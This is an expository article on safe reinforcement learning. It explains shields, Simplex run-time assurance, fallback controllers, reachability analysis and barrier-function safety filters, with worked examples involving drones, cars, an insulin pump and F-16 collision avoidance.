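# Shields and Fallback Controllers for Learners that Explore Optimistically

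## Why a learner that explores needs a fallback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. This is a poor way to learn when some errors are permanent. For example, a program learning to fly a drone can destroy the drone. One family of remedies pairs the learning program (the *learner*) with a second controller that people have reason to trust (the *fallback controller*). A *monitor* checks each action the learner proposes and decides whether the learner or the fallback controller acts. Replacing or altering the learner's action is called an *override*. Engineers have built this arrangement under several names, including shields, safety filters and Simplex designs. A Simplex design hands control to a certified controller, meaning one with a proof of safety.

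Most of this work uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (such as a drone's position and battery level), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the learner takes a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the learner looks for one with a high long-run total reward, usually without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand. The learner often gathers experience in *episodes*, runs that end with the system back at a starting state.

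*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that delivers a package across a grid of city blocks. From one cell, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability *p*; otherwise, the wind carries it diagonally into a building.

### Optimism, and what it takes for granted

A learner has to decide how often to try things it knows little about. A standard answer is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*: treat every option as if it were as good as the data still allow, then take the one that looks best. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the simplest case, a repeated choice among fixed options with noisy rewards. For each option the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound:

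average reward so far + √(2 ln(*T*²/δ) / *N*)

*N* is the number of times the learner has taken the option, *T* is the total number of rounds, and δ is a small number that sets how confident we must be in the bound. The square root is a margin of error, which is wide for options the learner has rarely tried.

Suppose the drone will make 10,000 deliveries and can fly along a river, for a true average reward of 0.8, or over a park, for a true average of 0.3. Rewards vary a great deal between deliveries (a standard deviation of 1), so a few flights can't reliably show which route is better. With δ = 0.01, after 400 river flights and 25 park flights whose observed averages happen to match the true ones, the bounds are 0.8 + 0.34 = 1.14 for the river and 0.3 + 1.36 = 1.66 for the park. The algorithm picks the park because 25 flights are too few to rule out a much higher true average there. Each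 further park flight narrows the margin, and if the observed average stays at 0.3, the park's bound drops below 1.14 after about 66 park flights in all. The proof by Chen and colleagues caps the expected number of park flights over the whole run at about 739, so the expected loss is at most about 370 units of reward, out of the 8,000 that the river alone would have brought in.

The same idea applies to full Markov decision processes. The learner keeps a *confidence set* of all environment models consistent with the data at a stated probability, and plans as if the most rewarding model in the set were true. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that either this model is right and the learner gets the reward, or the results soon contradict the model and the learner removes it from the set.

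All of this assumes that a bad try does limited harm and that the learner then gets to choose again. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the usual forms of this assumption. In repeated-choice problems, theorists bound the rewards. In Markov decision processes, they suppose that the environment resets after each episode, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call that last property ergodicity, which informally means that the learner can eventually recover from any mistake. They object that researchers present it as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration.

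### Adding an option that cannot be undone

The drone might also have a third route, between two towers, that it has never flown. With *N* = 0 the margin of error is infinite, so the algorithm flies this route before it has finished comparing the other two. It tries every option once before it does anything else. If the gap is too narrow and there is no spare drone, the run can end on the third delivery, losing nearly all of the 8,000 units. The optimistic rule is working as it did with the park, but the possible loss from one try is no longer small.

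A large penalty for crashing does not fix this, because the learner finds out about the penalty by paying it. Liaw and Plaut prove a stark version. In their model the learner sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, there are reward functions under which any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. (Regret is the reward lost compared with the best available behaviour, and much of the theory consists of bounds on it.)

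A natural alternative is *pessimism*, where the learner uses the same confidence set but acts as if the worst outcome consistent with the data were true. In the example, it subtracts the margin of error instead of adding it. The river route's lower bound is 0.8 − 0.34 = 0.46, the park route's is negative, and the tower route has none, so the drone flies along the river.

The pessimist also keeps flying along the river forever. Suppose the tower route is perfectly safe and averages 0.95. The pessimist then loses 0.15 on each delivery, or about 1,500 units over the full run, which is several times what the optimist lost by exploring the park. More river flights don't change this, because they give no information about the towers. Pessimism is a sound rule for a learner that has only a fixed set of old data, and Chen and colleagues prove strong guarantees for it in that setting. But a learner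 that uses it to explore never learns about the unknown options, including the safe ones.

No compromise between the two is guaranteed to work either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without something extra, such as prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous or a mentor to ask. Shields and related methods rely on a fallback known to be safe, together with some knowledge of how the system moves.

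### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Reward and safety are separate quantities, so a learner can treat them differently. The common design is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety, and *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes its method in almost those words. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) base both the optimism and the pessimism on one confidence set, which contains all the models whose predictions stay within a stated margin of a model fitted to the data. The margin is wider where the data are thin. The learner explores optimistically, while the monitor evaluates the fallback under the worst model in the set.

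Some learners, however, are optimistic about safety costs as well as rewards. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one whose exploration policy uses the low end of the estimated range for safety costs, to reduce over-cautious exploration. That estimate can be below the limit when the true cost is above it, so such a design gives up some protection during learning to gain information.

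The pessimistic half is usually a single rule that allows an action only if the fallback controller could keep the system safe from every state the action might lead to. A state is *recoverable* if some available controller can avoid failure from it. The rule keeps the system in the recoverable states that its own fallback can handle.

The monitor only has to check what happens if the learner takes one action and the fallback controls the system from then on. Suppose the fallback can keep the system safe from the current state. If the monitor allows only actions that keep this true, it remains true at every later step. When the learner proposes an action that fails the check, the fallback takes over from a state in which it can keep the system safe. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to verify the learner, which may be a half-trained neural network whose next action is unpredictable.

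Checking whether the next state is a failure would not be enough. In one cell of the drone grid, beside a building, the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it heads north or east. The drone is still intact there, but Koenighofer and colleagues class the cell as dangerous because the wind can force a crash. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that many conventional enforcement tools step in only once the observed behaviour would start to break the specification. That may be too late for a system with momentum.

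Moldovan and Abbeel show why it matters to have a specific fallback. Suppose there are two equally likely versions of the world, one where the way home is up and one where it is left. A way home exists in both, but setting out is unsafe because the learner cannot tell which one to take. Their definition of safety therefore requires a single return policy that succeeds with at least a chosen probability, averaged over everything the learner considers possible. Worst-case monitoring is stricter because it requires a single fallback that works in every model in the confidence set.

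The rule also partly solves the pessimist's problem. The drone may approach the towers as long as it can still turn back, and it can use wind measurements taken on the way to shrink the confidence set. If the new data rule out the bad cases, the monitor can allow the next few metres. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to a novice with a model helicopter, who at first flies it so low that cutting the power would still land it safely. The method works only if measurements on one side of a boundary give information about the other side. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the drone from crossing.

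### What "safe" can require

Designs differ in what they mean by keeping the system safe. The strictest requirement is that the system never fails, whatever the environment does. To meet it, Koenighofer and colleagues drop the probabilities from the model and treat the wind as an opponent, so an unlikely gust counts exactly as much as a likely one. Some systems cannot meet this requirement, because some gust or sensor fault would make any controller fail.

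A weaker requirement allows failure with at most a set probability, normally within a set number of steps. The step limit is needed because a small constant risk, repeated indefinitely, makes failure almost certain. In one simulation, the wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing a drone, and the shields limited the risk of a crash over 20 steps to 0, 3 or 5 percent. With the limit at zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. At 3 or 5 percent, it flew between the buildings, a little further from the walls than a drone with no shield. It also learned faster and received more reward than the drone with no shield or the one with a limit of zero. Although this was a single small grid, it shows that the choice of requirement can greatly affect what a learner does and how well it performs.

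The third requirement is that the expected total cost of an episode stay within a fixed budget, where each action has a cost as well as a reward. This setting is called a *constrained* Markov decision process. It suits wear, fuel or minor bumps. It is less well suited to disasters, because the average can stay within budget even when some episodes end in one. If a crash costs 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred is within budget. The recoverability rule also changes. In the design of Wendl and colleagues, the monitor adds the cost already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost once the fallback has taken over, and it overrides the learner if the sum reaches the budget.

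Any of the three requirements can apply to the finished policy alone or to the whole of learning, and the difference is large for a learner that explores. Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that standard methods for constrained problems give no safety guarantee during learning. Wendl and colleagues require every episode to stay within budget, and prove that their method achieves this with probability 1 − δ. Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, for instance because the true dynamics lie outside the confidence set, and it is separate from any risk or cost that the requirement already permits.

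### Two meanings of "conservative"

The word "conservative" has two meanings in this literature. A *conservative fallback* earns little reward, for example because it hovers, brakes, or takes a longer route. Wendl and colleagues use the word roughly this way when they start from policies that are "suboptimal yet conservative". A *conservative monitor* intervenes early and blocks actions that would have been safe, often for computational reasons. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any exploration policy meets their safety definition is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for every case is known. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can compute, which rules out some safe policies.

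How much reward a fallback earns and how readily the monitor intervenes vary independently. A drone whose fallback is to land immediately earns nothing during an override, but its monitor can be very permissive if there is flat ground everywhere. Another drone's fallback may deliver parcels almost as well as the learner, while its monitor intervenes so early that the learner hardly ever flies. A low-earning fallback reduces reward only while it is in control, whereas a monitor that intervenes early keeps the learner out of states it could have learned from. A better fallback policy does not recover that information unless it can also rescue the system from more states.

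## Simplex designs: when to hand control to a certified controller

The Simplex architecture began as a way to change the control software in a factory without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

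The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the new program never affects the output, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in it brings down the system. Sha and colleagues proposed running two programs that may give different outputs, as long as both meet the same basic requirements. They compare this to the oxygen masks on an airliner, which work less well than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the design on a machine for making semiconductors. Sha (2001) later summarised the general principle in the title of an article, "Using simplicity to control complexity".

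*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow, verified one and a fast, unverified one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. When it finishes, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

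A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, since there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's approach doesn't require the monitor to establish correctness, as long as the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have over 25 years of service. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

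### Finding the recoverable region

Engineers verify two of the three parts of a Simplex design, the fallback controller and the monitor, but not the learner. Most of their effort goes into finding the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe.

One tool for deciding when to hand over control is a Lyapunov function. It assigns each state a number that keeps falling while the fallback is in control, much as a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction. If every state with a value of 1 or less is within the safety limits, the fallback can safely take over in any of those states, because the value will never rise above 1.

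Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a small example. An object has a position *x* and a velocity *v*, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback pulls it towards the centre like a damped spring, with acceleration −*x* − *v*. Their Lyapunov function is

*V* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*²

Under the fallback, *V* changes at a rate of −0.2*x*² − 2*v*², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. All states with *V* ≤ 1 lie within the limits, so they form a recoverable region. An object at *x* = 0.5 with *v* = 0.5 has a *V* of about 0.63, so the fallback can take over. An object at *x* = 0.9 with *v* = 0.9 is also within both limits, but its *V* is about 2, and the fallback can't stop it before it passes *x* = 1.

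This region covers about 69 percent of the states within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback can handle a larger region, so a monitor that relies on this one will sometimes override the learner unnecessarily.

If the dynamics and the limits are linear, engineers can compute a fallback and a monitor together by solving a standard optimisation problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that nonlinear systems have no such direct method, which has kept Simplex from wider use. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find the safe region with barrier certificates, which are related to Lyapunov functions. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, look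 for fallbacks that have a larger safe region and bring the system back by a deadline.

### A car heading for a wall

The monitor also has to allow for the time between its decisions. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. If the monitor decides every 0.1 s, the car travels 1 m between decisions, so the fallback must take over by about 11 m from the wall.

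Suppose the monitor only checks whether the car could stop from its present position. At 10.5 m from the wall it could, so the monitor lets the learner drive for another step. At the next decision the car is 9.5 m from the wall and still needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. A monitor that also checks the position one step ahead starts braking at 10.5 m, and the car stops half a metre short of the wall.

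The 11 m figure assumes that the learner holds its speed. If the car accelerated at 3 m/s² during the step, it would reach 10.3 m/s and need 10.6 m to stop, so the fallback would have to take over at about 11.6 m. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) lists three ways to allow for this. The monitor can simulate one step with the learner's proposed command, or compute every state the system could reach within a step. The third and crudest way is to shrink the recoverable region by the most that any command could change the state in one step.

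A stronger fallback lets the learner keep control for longer. With brakes that really deliver 8 m/s², the car stops in 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m, and the learner can keep driving until it is about 7.25 m from the wall. In other systems the fallback is weak and can't be made much stronger. Phan and colleagues also study an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin already delivered, so the strongest fallback is to switch the pump off. The monitor has to reject a dose if the patient's blood glucose could later fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off.

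*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular switching rule and shows that it is unsafe. The rule simulates the learner instead of the fallback, and overrides the learner only if the simulation ends in a crash. In the car example, a half-second simulation first predicts a crash when the car is 5 m from the wall. Braking from there, the car still hits the wall at about 7 m/s. A longer simulation gives an earlier warning, but for any fixed length, some systems pass their point of no return before the warning comes.

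Simulating the fallback from the predicted next state is a sound alternative to computing the whole recoverable region in advance. The simulated path has to stay within the safety limits and end in a state the system can maintain indefinitely, such as being parked for a car or flying in a holding circle for an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues recommend this method for complicated machines, whose full region may be impossible to compute. It also works better in changing surroundings, because engineers only need to update the simulation. But predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, so a fallback that takes a long time to reach safety is harder to check.

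### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex design disabled the advanced controller after an unrecoverable command until someone manually switched it back on. That makes sense for a faulty software upgrade, but a learner under this rule would stop gathering its own experience after its first serious mistake.

If the fallback returns control as soon as the learner's command passes the test again, the system is still at the very edge of the recoverable region, and control can switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. For example, when a car is behind a slower lorry, the fallback brakes for a tenth of a second, the gap becomes just large enough, the learner accelerates, and the fallback brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. Safety filters reduce chattering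 by adjusting the learner's command instead of replacing it.

To avoid overriding the learner again too soon, Simplex designs usually make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that drives at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. That distance consists of 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors. The learner gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which guarantees several steps without another override.

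For the pancreas, control returned to the learner only if a simulation some way ahead showed that the learner would not trigger another override. The choice of condition for returning control affects how often the system switches controllers but not whether it is safe, because the monitor keeps testing every command after the learner resumes.

Their design, Neural Simplex, also retrains the learner while the fallback is in control. The learner keeps proposing commands, and the software simulates each one for a single step without sending it to the machine. Commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region receive a large penalty. In the rover study, the fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the learner on its own from 1,000 starting positions. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100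 of those runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. The number of runs in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these results don't show how the learner would perform on new terrain.

### Using a fallback that nobody has verified

The designs so far require a proof that the fallback is safe before the system starts. This rules out many of the best controllers, such as neural networks and programs that re-plan a route at every step. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement in Black-Box Simplex, where the monitor checks each of the fallback's plans as it arrives.

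At every step, the learner proposes one command and the fallback builds a plan that starts with it. For a car, the plan might be to drive on for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop and stay there. The monitor simulates the whole plan and replaces the stored plan with it only if the new plan is safe forever. The car then carries out the next command from the stored plan.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a plan known to be safe, and the monitor only replaces it with another safe plan, so the machine is always following a safe plan. If the fallback produces nonsense, or the monitor runs out of time to check a plan, the machine keeps following the old one. A second theorem shows that the monitor never overrides the learner, provided that the learner's commands are all recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback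 therefore restricts the learner more but does not make the system unsafe.

All of this depends on an accurate model of the machine. Under uncertainty, the monitor has to check every path the machine might take. A stored plan doesn't react to gusts or sensor errors, so the range of possible positions can widen with each step, which makes long plans harder to approve. In a simulation of seven robots, these checks took about 2 milliseconds.

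Mehmood and colleagues also tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters crossing from one side of a circle to the other. The fallback came from neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with its separation limit set at 1,500 feet, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, an unprogrammed pattern resembling a roundabout emerged, and the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

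With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,600 feet apart and disturbed their original routes much less.

The simulation may be too slow for large groups. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, and could check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe if the check ran late, but the learner would lose control more often.

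### Searching for the best switching rule

Even with an exact recoverable region, the monitor may override the learner more than it needs to. Miller and colleagues give an example with two safe states. The untrusted controller only moves the system back and forth between them, so it could run all the time without causing harm. The fallback is safe in one state but causes a failure if it takes over in the other. The standard rule never lets the untrusted controller act, because its first move leads to the state that the fallback can't handle.

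Their solution is to use reinforcement learning on the switching rule itself. The rule earns a reward, for instance one point for every step in which the untrusted controller acts, and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. For a deterministic system, they set the size of the penalty to

*r*ₘₐₓ / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward for one step, *n* is the number of states, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The total reward from a run can't exceed *r*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). Dividing by γⁿ makes the penalty large enough to outweigh that total even if the failure comes late and the penalty is discounted. Any fixed rule that leads to failure therefore has a negative total, so the best rule must be safe if its total is zero or more.

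The formula can give impractically large penalties. With a million states and γ = 0.995, the penalty would have more than 2,000 digits. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states with the number of steps in a run, usually 400, which gives a penalty of about 1,500.

They compared the learned rule with one that computes all the states the untrusted controller could reach. In a scenario with aircraft flying among buildings, the learned rule let the untrusted controller act 89 percent of the time, against 48 percent for the other rule. The learned rule also let it act more often in two other scenarios, but less often in the remaining two. In one of those, where a vehicle had an obstacle in its path, the untrusted controller acted 53 percent of the time under the learned rule and 78 percent under the other.

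Neither rule led to a safety violation in 100 random trials of each scenario, but zero failures in 100 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The proof doesn't rule out failures at that rate, because it applies to the exact optimal rule and not to the trained neural network.

A bigger problem for exploration is that the method treats the untrusted controller as fixed, which in these experiments was a hand-written formula. The method allows extra freedom partly because this controller is known to recover from dangerous states on its own, and a learner that is still changing may not keep behaving the same way. The standard Simplex rule is more restrictive, but it remains valid however the learner changes.

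### How early to intervene in practice

Aerospace engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. They are interested in it because commercial aviation requires strict evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and such evidence is very hard to produce for a complex or learned controller. The standards organisation ASTM has published a standard for using run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in the main controller's safety, not substitute for it.

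The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16s since late 2014, is one example, with a human pilot in place of the learner. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue shows that Auto GCAS can work in a real emergency, but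 a single case can't show how often it fails or intervenes needlessly.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. This order mattered because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot in a study of its introduction thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so, leaving them with no protection. Hobbs and colleagues say that the order proved critical to the system's acceptance.

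To avoid such false alarms, engineers needed to know when pilots would consider an intervention premature. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system intervenes only when less time than that remains, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention doesn't count as a nuisance.

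The same measure applies to the car. At 10 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², the car is 25 m from the wall 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An override further away than that would be a nuisance, and one closer than about 11 m would be too late. The Simplex test gives only the 11 m limit. The 25 m limit depends on how disruptive an unnecessary override is, which varies between systems. Hobbs and colleagues contrast aircraft with lift doors, where a false alarm only means someone has to take the stairs, so designers can let the doors reopen at the slightest doubt.

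Auto GCAS is designed not to activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting system has failed. The last exception prevents the fallback from causing a crash itself. With a faulty navigation system, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety margins for low flying.

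The F-16 version uses a single manoeuvre, which matches the pilots' own training and helped to win their trust. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine. More manoeuvres allow later intervention, because the monitor can wait until only one of them would still work, but they complicate monitoring when there are several hazards. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first. For example, an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also enter a forbidden zone may pull up into the zone.

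## Safety filters for continuous systems

The car heading for a wall was an easy case because one formula gives its stopping distance at any speed. Most machines have no such formula, and engineers can't check a drone's states one at a time because its position, tilt and speed vary continuously. A *safety filter* is a monitor and override for continuous systems. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the main kinds and shows that the safety of all of them follows from the rule introduced earlier, which allows an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. The filters differ in how they check this, and therefore in how many safe actions they block.

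A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if some controller can keep the system inside it forever. The states in which a car is parked clear of a wall form such a set, but a filter that allowed only those states would never let the car move. The largest such set that contains no failures is the *maximal controlled-invariant set*, also known as the viability kernel. It contains exactly the recoverable states. For a car that approaches the wall at speed *v* and can brake at 5 m/s², it consists of all states where the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/10.

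A perfect filter would block an action only if the action could take the system out of this set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner behind such a filter can still reach the best safe performance. But according to Hsu and colleagues, nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots of practical interest.

### Reachability

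Hamilton-Jacobi reachability tries to compute the whole safe set in advance. It needs a model of the dynamics, limits on the disturbances, and a margin *g*(*x*) that is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to a wall. The method treats safety as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbances. Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the theory of these games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, showed how to replace the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the question of how close they get.

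The answer is a value *V* for each state. The computation starts at the end of the game, where *V* equals *g*, and works backwards:

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), maxᵤ min_w *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)) }

Here *f* gives the next state after control *u* and disturbance *w*. The controller picks the *u* that leads to the highest value, assuming the worst *w* in response. The outer minimum records the smallest margin along the path, so a crash still counts even if the system later moves away from the wall.

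Once the values stop changing, the states with *V* ≥ 0 are the maximal controlled-invariant set. The computation also gives the best possible fallback, which is to choose the control with the highest worst-case value. The filter allows the learner's action if the worst next state has *V* ≥ 0, and otherwise uses this fallback.

Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s. With reliable brakes it can stop 2 m short, so *V* = 2. If a wet road might reduce its braking to 4 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance is 12.5 m, so *V* = −0.5 and the same state is outside the set. The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

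Computing *V* becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. The standard method stores *V* on a grid of states. With 50 points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 2,500 points. Six variables need about 16 billion, and the twelve that describe a drone's position, orientation and rates of motion need about 240 billion billion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. Engineers can sometimes handle more by splitting a system into smaller parts, if its dynamics allow it.

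### Barrier functions

A control barrier function asks for less. Engineers supply a function *h* that is zero or more on some safe set, which needn't be the largest. The filter then limits how fast *h* may shrink:

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) *h*(current state)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the system may use up in one step. If *h* starts at zero or more, the right-hand side is never negative, so *h* never becomes negative.

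For the car, let *h* be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 15 m from the wall and 10 m/s, *h* = 15 − 10 = 5. With α = 0.2 and a step of 0.1 s, *h* must be at least 4 after the step. The learner selects an acceleration of 3 m/s². After the step, the car would be 13.985 m from the wall at 10.3 m/s and need 10.609 m to stop, so *h* would be about 3.4, below the required 4.

The filter now looks for the acceleration *u* closest to the learner's that meets the condition. Apart from a tiny term in *u*², *h* after the step is 4 − 0.205*u*, so the problem is:

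minimise (*u* − 3)² subject to 4 − 0.205*u* ≥ 4 and −5 ≤ *u* ≤ 3

The answer is *u* = 0, so the car holds its speed. A problem like this, with a squared objective and linear conditions, is called a quadratic programme, and a computer can solve it at every step. In continuous time, the condition is exactly linear if the control enters the dynamics linearly.

The hard part is finding a valid *h*. The distance to the wall, for example, is not valid. At 10 m/s with α = 0.2, a filter using it would not require braking until the car was 5 m away, but the car needs 10 m to stop. At 4.8 m the filter would require braking at 8 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, so the quadratic programme would have no solution. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that defining a geometric limit does not ensure that any available control can keep the system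 within it.

The *h* that worked for the car is its reachability value. Hsu and colleagues point out that whenever *V* is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function for the maximal set. Other ways of finding *h* work only for restricted classes of system or become impractical as systems grow. A barrier function therefore lets the filter run with little computation, but moves much of the original difficulty to the design stage.

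### Replacing an action or adjusting it

The reachability filter above replaces the learner's action completely, while the barrier filter changes it as little as possible. The table compares the two for a car at 10 m/s whose learner always outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s². Negative values indicate braking.

| Distance to wall | Replacement filter | Barrier filter (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
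| 15 m | 3 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 13 m | 3 m/s² | about −2 m/s² |
| 11 m | −5 m/s² | about −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The replacement filter intervenes later and then brakes as hard as it can, while the barrier filter starts earlier and increases its adjustment gradually, which avoids chattering. Both filters keep the car in the same set of states, and α only controls how early the adjustment begins. With α = 0.05, the barrier filter would already forbid acceleration at 30 m. With α = 1, it would intervene only when the next step would otherwise leave the set, as the replacement filter does.

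Hobbs and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four filters, two that replace actions and two that adjust them. In each pair, one filter used a formula for the safe set and the other simulated the fallback. The two replacement filters behaved almost identically, and so did the two adjusting filters, which were slightly more cautious. In this simple system, the type of override affected behaviour much more than how the filter worked out what was safe.

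Gradual adjustment matters most when people are at the controls. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for motor racing that uses both reachability and barrier functions and changes the human driver's actions as little as possible. Adjustment takes more computation than replacement and requires derivatives of the dynamics. Replacement needs only a yes-or-no test, so it also works with simulators that don't provide derivatives.

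### Planning a way back

A third approach is to search at every step for a safe plan from the system's current state, instead of describing the safe set in advance.

The predictive safety filter in Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches for a plan of, say, 20 controls. Every state along the way must stay within the safety limits, and the last must lie in a *terminal set*, where a simple known controller can keep the system safe forever. For a car, the terminal set might be all states in which it is parked. The filter picks a qualifying plan whose first control is as close as possible to the learner's action, and applies that control. If the learner's action is the start of a safe plan, the filter applies it unchanged.

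The search may fail at the next step. The simple controller keeps the system safe but doesn't always keep it inside the terminal set, so there may be no new 20-step plan that ends there. The filter then uses the previous plan. The system has carried out that plan's first control and is now where the plan predicted, so the other 19 controls still lead safely into the terminal set. If the search keeps failing, the filter applies them one at a time until the system reaches the terminal set and the simple controller takes over. Black-Box Simplex relies on the same argument.

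Hsu and colleagues apply a safety filter to a robot that explores an unmapped building. The filter accepts a move only if the robot could then stop within space that its sensors have already shown to be free. New observations can only add to this free space, so an old stopping plan stays valid. The robot can therefore explore the whole building, provided nothing else in it moves.

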